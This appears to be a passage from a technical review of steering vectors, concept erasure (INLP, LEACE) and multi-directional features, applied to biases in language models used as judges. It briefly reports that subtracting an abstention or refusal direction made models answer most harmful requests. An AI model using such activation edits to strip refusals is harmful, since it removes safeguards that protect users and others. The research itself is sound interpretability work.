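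On average the vectors made the intended answer more likely, but for about a third of the questions they made it less likely. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets. Steering had larger effects and fewer reversals on datasets where the individual differences had high cosines with their mean. The average of these cosines, c, is easy to compute for models used as judges. If all the differences have the same length, their mean accounts for c² of their average squared length, so when c is 0.5 it accounts for 25%.

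Reversals don't prove that the behaviour is non-linear. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) had earlier found a simpler cause for some of them. They steered Llama-2-7B-chat and Qwen-1.5-14B-chat on 40 datasets at seven strengths and fitted a line to each question's logit difference across those strengths. In several datasets, almost half of the slopes were negative, meaning that steering had the opposite of the intended effect, and the slopes often formed two clusters.

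The letter of the intended answer explained a large part of this variation in some datasets. Suppose a vector raises the intended answer by 0.5 and also raises "A" by 1 relative to "B". The slope is then 1.5 when the intended answer is A and −0.5 when it is B. If each letter is the intended answer equally often, the average slope is 0.5, but the vector has the opposite of its intended effect on half of the questions. Tan and colleagues had balanced the letters before fitting their vectors, so the imbalance came from how the model responded to steering, not from an uneven dataset. Much of the variation remained unexplained. Tan and colleagues suggest that some behaviours may have no linear representation, or may be several behaviours.

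Braun (2026) favours a non-linear explanation, concluding in the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* that a constant vector is often too simple to approximate how the model represents the behaviour. But a dataset that mixes two separate linear behaviours would also produce low cosines, overlapping groups and unreliable steering, so we can't use these measurements to distinguish such a mixture from a non-linear representation.

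In the same experiments, Braun and colleagues fitted vectors with seven prompt formats, which differed in whether they included instructions, worked examples or the answer itself. Cosine similarities between vectors for the same behaviour ranged from 0.07 to 0.86, yet no format clearly steered better than the others. If nearly perpendicular vectors can steer a behaviour about equally well, then successful steering with one of them doesn't show that it is the model's own feature.

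These results come from older models, and the size of the problem may differ in newer ones. *Steering off Course* tested three other steering methods on up to 36 models from 14 families and found that their effectiveness varied substantially. For judges, the problem could be measured as the share of clean answers whose score rises when the vector should lower it. Small reversals don't show up in whole-number scores, so researchers should calculate this share from probability-weighted mean scores.

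### Overlap between biases

A model could also represent several biases with the same feature. Gupta and colleagues compared the vectors for different cues in Qwen2.5-7B and found four that pointed in similar directions. The cues were an answer suggested by the user, an irrelevant fact that pointed to a wrong answer, worked examples with wrong answers, and worked examples with a misleading pattern. They then checked whether these four biases also clustered in other models.

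| Model | Mean cosine within the group | Mean cosine of other pairs | Rank among all groups of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.63 | 0.17 | 1 of 35 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.32 | 0.24 | 3 of 15 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.20 | 0.13 | 6 of 35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.07 | 0.07 | 19 of 35 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 0.25 | 0.29 | 8 of 15 |

Qwen ranks first, as expected, because Gupta and colleagues chose the group from Qwen's own results. The other four models are the better test, and only Gemma and Mistral show a similar but weaker group. Every model received the same cues, so if the overlap came from the biases themselves, it should appear in all five. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the overlap depends on the model.

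Noise could make Llama's vectors look more separate than they are. Vectors for the same bias from different datasets had an average cosine of 0.47 on Llama, compared with 0.69 on Qwen. If two biases shared the same direction and each dataset added independent noise, the cosine between their vectors would be about √(c_A c_B), where c_A and c_B are the average cosines within each bias. Over the six pairs in the group, this gives 0.38 for Llama and 0.74 for Qwen, while the measured values were 0.07 and 0.63. Noise therefore explains some of the gap between the models, but Llama's vectors are still far less similar than a shared direction would make them. The exception is the suggested answer and the irrelevant fact, whose averaged vectors had a cosine of 0.56 on Llama.

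Probes gave a similar result. When Gupta and colleagues used the vector for one bias in the group to predict whether another would flip an answer, the average AUROC was 0.79 on Qwen and 0.55 on Llama. They also fitted a pooled vector to all the biases except one, and on both models the omitted bias's own vector always did better than the pooled one.

Biases that produce similar behaviour can also have different directions. A user's suggested answer and a fake earlier reply by the assistant both anchor the model to a particular option, but the cosine between their vectors was −0.25 on Llama, 0.12 on Mistral, 0.33 on OLMo, 0.34 on Qwen and 0.40 on Gemma. OLMo's figure is uncertain because the model resisted the fake reply on only 28 questions. Because the cosine is negative on Llama, subtracting either vector there pushes the state slightly towards the other.

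Cosines can understate how much two biases share. For example, the vectors (1, 10) and (1, −10) have a cosine of −0.98, but if only the first dimension affects the answer, steering with either has the same effect. Something similar may happen on Llama, where another bias's vector recovered about three-quarters as many answers as the right one did.

Refusals show the same pattern. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) compared vectors for 11 categories of refused requests. The cosine between two vectors was typically 0.4–0.6, and several pairs were almost perpendicular. Yet steering along any of the vectors produced much the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and refusing harmless ones. The paper's explanation is that the categories share a core of features, while other features specific to each category influence the style of the refusal. Biases in a judge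 could have a similar structure, with a shared component that lowers scores and a smaller component specific to each cue.

### Removing everything a linear classifier can use

If a bias occupies several dimensions, a researcher can remove all of them. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP), a method from 2020, first trains a linear classifier to detect the concept and removes the component of every hidden state along the classifier's weight vector. It then trains a new classifier on what remains, and repeats this until the classifiers do no better than chance. If w_1 to w_k are the removed directions, at right angles and of length 1,

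h′ = h − Σ (w_j · h) w_j

Repetition matters because removing one direction can leave part of the difference between the groups, as in the hiring example. In two dimensions, a second round would remove the rest of that difference, along with everything else in the state. Real hidden states have thousands of dimensions, so a second round leaves most of the state intact, but each extra dimension that INLP removes may contain information about how good the answer is.

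LEACE, from 2023, avoids the repeated rounds. It finds the smallest average squared change that gives both groups the same mean. With two groups, the formula is

h′ = h − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(h − μ) / (δᵀΣ⁻¹δ)] δ

where μ and Σ are the mean and covariance of all the states together. The fraction uses the linear discriminant to measure how far to move the state, and the state then moves along the mean difference. For two groups of equal size whose means differ by δ = (1, 1), with variances of 4 and 1 within each group, the fraction is 0.2x + 0.8y, where (x, y) is the state's position relative to μ. The two group means lie at (0.5, 0.5) and (−0.5, −0.5), so both move to (0, 0), and the method uses up only one dimension.

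LEACE guarantees that no linear classifier can predict the concept with a lower expected loss than one that ignores the hidden state. For a convex loss, such as the logistic loss, a linear classifier's average loss on a group is at least its loss at the group's mean. LEACE gives both groups the same mean, so a constant prediction, equal to the classifier's output at that mean, does at least as well.

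This guarantee does not rule out a linear threshold with high accuracy. Suppose one group has nine states at 1 and one at −9, and the other has nine at −1 and one at 9. Both means are 0, but a threshold at 0 classifies 90% of the states correctly. The guarantee also covers only linear classifiers and the data used for fitting, but the judge's remaining layers are non-linear.

The two suspicions from the start of this section show why that matters. With equal numbers of clean and cued inputs, LEACE moves the clean state to (1, 1) and the two cued states to (3, −1) and (−1, 3). This makes the group means equal, but the clean answer scores 5, a point lower than before, and the cued answers score 4.5, so some of the bias remains.

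### Combining vectors and separating them

Other methods build a correction from several vectors. *Steering Towards Fairness* (2025), a study of political bias, fits one vector at each of five layers and gives each a quality score:

q = 0.6 × accuracy + 0.4 × min(separation / 2, 1)

Separation is the distance between the two groups' average projections, divided by the pooled standard deviation of the projections. The method weights each vector by its separation, adds the weighted vectors and scales the sum to length 1. The result is one direction, so the ensemble can't represent a bias that needs two. It also mixes vectors from layers 8 to 24, although directions change with depth. It gives more weight to vectors that separate the groups well, whether or not they steer the model well.

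A correction with several dimensions needs a separate strength for each vector:

h′ = h − Σ α_k v_k

These strengths depend on the overlap. Suppose we want to move a state back 5 units along each of two vectors with a cosine of 0.8, as in Qwen's group. Subtracting 5 units of each vector would move it back 5 + 0.8 × 5 = 9 units along each, so the right strength for each is 5/1.8, or about 2.8. For two vectors with a cosine of −0.25, like the anchoring pair on Llama, the right strength is 5/0.75, or about 6.7.

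If the vectors overlap enough, one shared direction can replace them. Lim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention is not Refusal, But It Affects Safety of Large Language Models*, did this for three types of question that a model can't answer reliably: questions with missing evidence, unsolvable mathematical problems and questions with false premises. They fitted vectors to these types, scaled each vector v_k to length 1 and stacked them as the rows of a matrix. They then used singular value decomposition to find the unit vector u that maximises Σ(u · v_k)². Unlike averaging, this method doesn't cancel out vectors that point in opposite directions.

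If K vectors all have the same positive cosine c with each other, their shared direction accounts for (1 + (K − 1)c)/K of their total squared length. For four vectors with the average cosines from Gupta and colleagues, this would be 72% on Qwen and 30% on Llama, compared with 25% for orthogonal vectors. A shared correction is therefore a reasonable idea for Qwen but a poor one for Llama.

The shared vector worked well for Lim and colleagues. Adding it made three models decline 78–100% of answerable questions from the sources used to fit it, and 88–93% from TriviaQA, a question set not used for fitting. But subtracting it also made the models answer 72–100% of harmful requests. Lim and colleagues tried to separate the two behaviours by removing the vector's projection onto a refusal direction, the same operation proposed earlier for separating a bias from real differences in quality. This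 weakened the side effect in two of the three models but did not eliminate it.

Perpendicular directions can still affect each other in later layers. Suppose the state is (3, 1) and the next layer adds max(x, 0) to the second value, where x is the first value. The result is (3, 4). If we remove the first direction before that layer, the state becomes (0, 1) and the layer leaves it unchanged. Removing the first direction has therefore changed the final value along the second from 4 to 1. Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025) observed this effect in real models in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*. They propose a stricter test called representational independence, which requires that removing either direction leaves the cosine between the hidden state and the other direction unchanged at every layer.

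### Cones of directions

Wollschläger and colleagues also tested the claim that a single direction controls refusal. They used gradient descent to find sets of perpendicular vectors b_1 to b_N for which every combination

r = Σ λ_k b_k, with all λ_k ≥ 0

controls refusal. These combinations form a cone. Adding r had to make the model refuse harmless requests, and removing it had to stop the model refusing harmful ones while leaving its answers to harmless requests alone. They sampled 256 directions from each cone and found cones of up to five dimensions in every Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 model they tested. The weakest directions became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in smaller models.

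One feature can produce a cone of directions that steer the model, so finding a cone doesn't by itself show that there are several features. Suppose the model responds only to movement along one unit vector g, and that g = (b_1 + … + b_5)/√5, where b_1, …, b_5 are perpendicular unit vectors. Each of them has a cosine of 0.45 with g, so adding any one of them has the same effect as adding g if we push about 2.2 times as far. The five vectors therefore span a five-dimensional cone of directions that steer the model.

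Removal is a harder test. If a state lies 10 units along g, removing b_1 leaves it 8 units along g, so most of the effect should survive. In the experiments, removing a single direction from the cone was often enough to eliminate the effect, which is better evidence for more complex geometry. Wollschläger and colleagues also found several directions that passed the independence test. On a small Gemma model, removing more of these directions together increased the effect, and removing four had a larger effect than removing the mean difference.

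They optimised all their directions for the same target responses, so the directions may not cover all the ways a model can refuse. Researchers could run the same search on a judge, with score shifts as the target. If subtracting two independent directions corrected more answers than subtracting the best single one, at the same total distance, that would be good evidence that the bias has more than one part.

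### Curved features

Some features can't be represented by a single direction. *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (2024) looked for features that occupy several dimensions and don't split into simpler independent ones. It found that GPT-2 and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week and the months in circles. Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B use these circles to calculate with dates, for example to work out which day comes two days after Saturday.

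A constant vector can't move a state from each day to the next. The seven steps around the circle lead back to the start, so they add up to zero and the mean difference is zero, even though every step has the same length. The correct operation is a rotation by θ = 360°/7, or about 51°:

(x, y) → (x cos θ − y sin θ, x sin θ + y cos θ)

*Spokes, not a Ring* (2026) revisits this example. Hidden states for weekdays in ordinary text can fall between the seven points. This might mean that the model uses the whole ring, or that the surrounding text shifts all seven points together. To tell which, the study took 32,799 excerpts that end in a weekday and replaced the final word with each of the seven days in turn, following the same idea as paired inputs for judges.

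Scores could also be arranged along a curve. Suppose a hypothetical judge places the scores from 1 to 10 along an arc, 18 degrees apart. The step from 6 to 4 and the step from 9 to 7 then have a cosine of only 0.59, so a vector fitted to one would work less well for the other. The differences would also spread over two dimensions, although the judge has only one bias. A researcher could easily test for this arrangement by fitting separate vectors to answers that started at 6 and at 9, then checking their cosine and whether each vector works on the other group.

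### The case for one direction

A single direction can be useful even if it is only an approximation, partly because it needs little data. Braun and colleagues found that vectors fitted to different random samples of 200–500 examples had cosines above 0.99, although samples of 5–30 gave very different vectors. Siddique and colleagues used 300 pairs for each social bias. Their vectors improved Mistral 7B's results by an average of 12.8% on new questions from BBQ, 8.3% on a second bias benchmark and 1% on a third, though some of the gain on BBQ may come from more "can't answer" responses.

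This stability is not evidence that the bias is one-dimensional. Two vectors fitted to separate samples of n pairs have a cosine of about

m² / (m² + T/n)

where m is again the length of the mean shift and T the total variance. If T = 2.5m², the cosine is 0.80 with 10 pairs and 0.99 with 250. But the mean still accounts for only 29% of the average squared shift, however many pairs we use. More data gives a more precise average without making the individual inputs any more alike.

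A stronger argument is that simple methods transfer better, although this applies to linear methods in general. Xu and colleagues' linear predictor of low scores did better than their decision trees on unseen benchmarks, but it combined up to 64 projections instead of using one.

One direction is also much easier to tune. Testing 15 strengths takes 15 trials for one vector, but testing every combination for five vectors takes 15⁵, or 759,375. If a cue moves different inputs by different amounts along the same line, more vectors won't help. For this reason, *Unsupervised Concept Vector Extraction for Bias Control in LLMs* (2025) keeps one vector and scales the steering strength by each input's projection onto it.

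It makes sense to start with one direction and add a second only if it reduces the average error per answer on new questions. The second direction should be compared with a better-tuned strength for the first, since both could fix the same errors. It also must not change scores that were already unbiased, and each added direction increases that risk.
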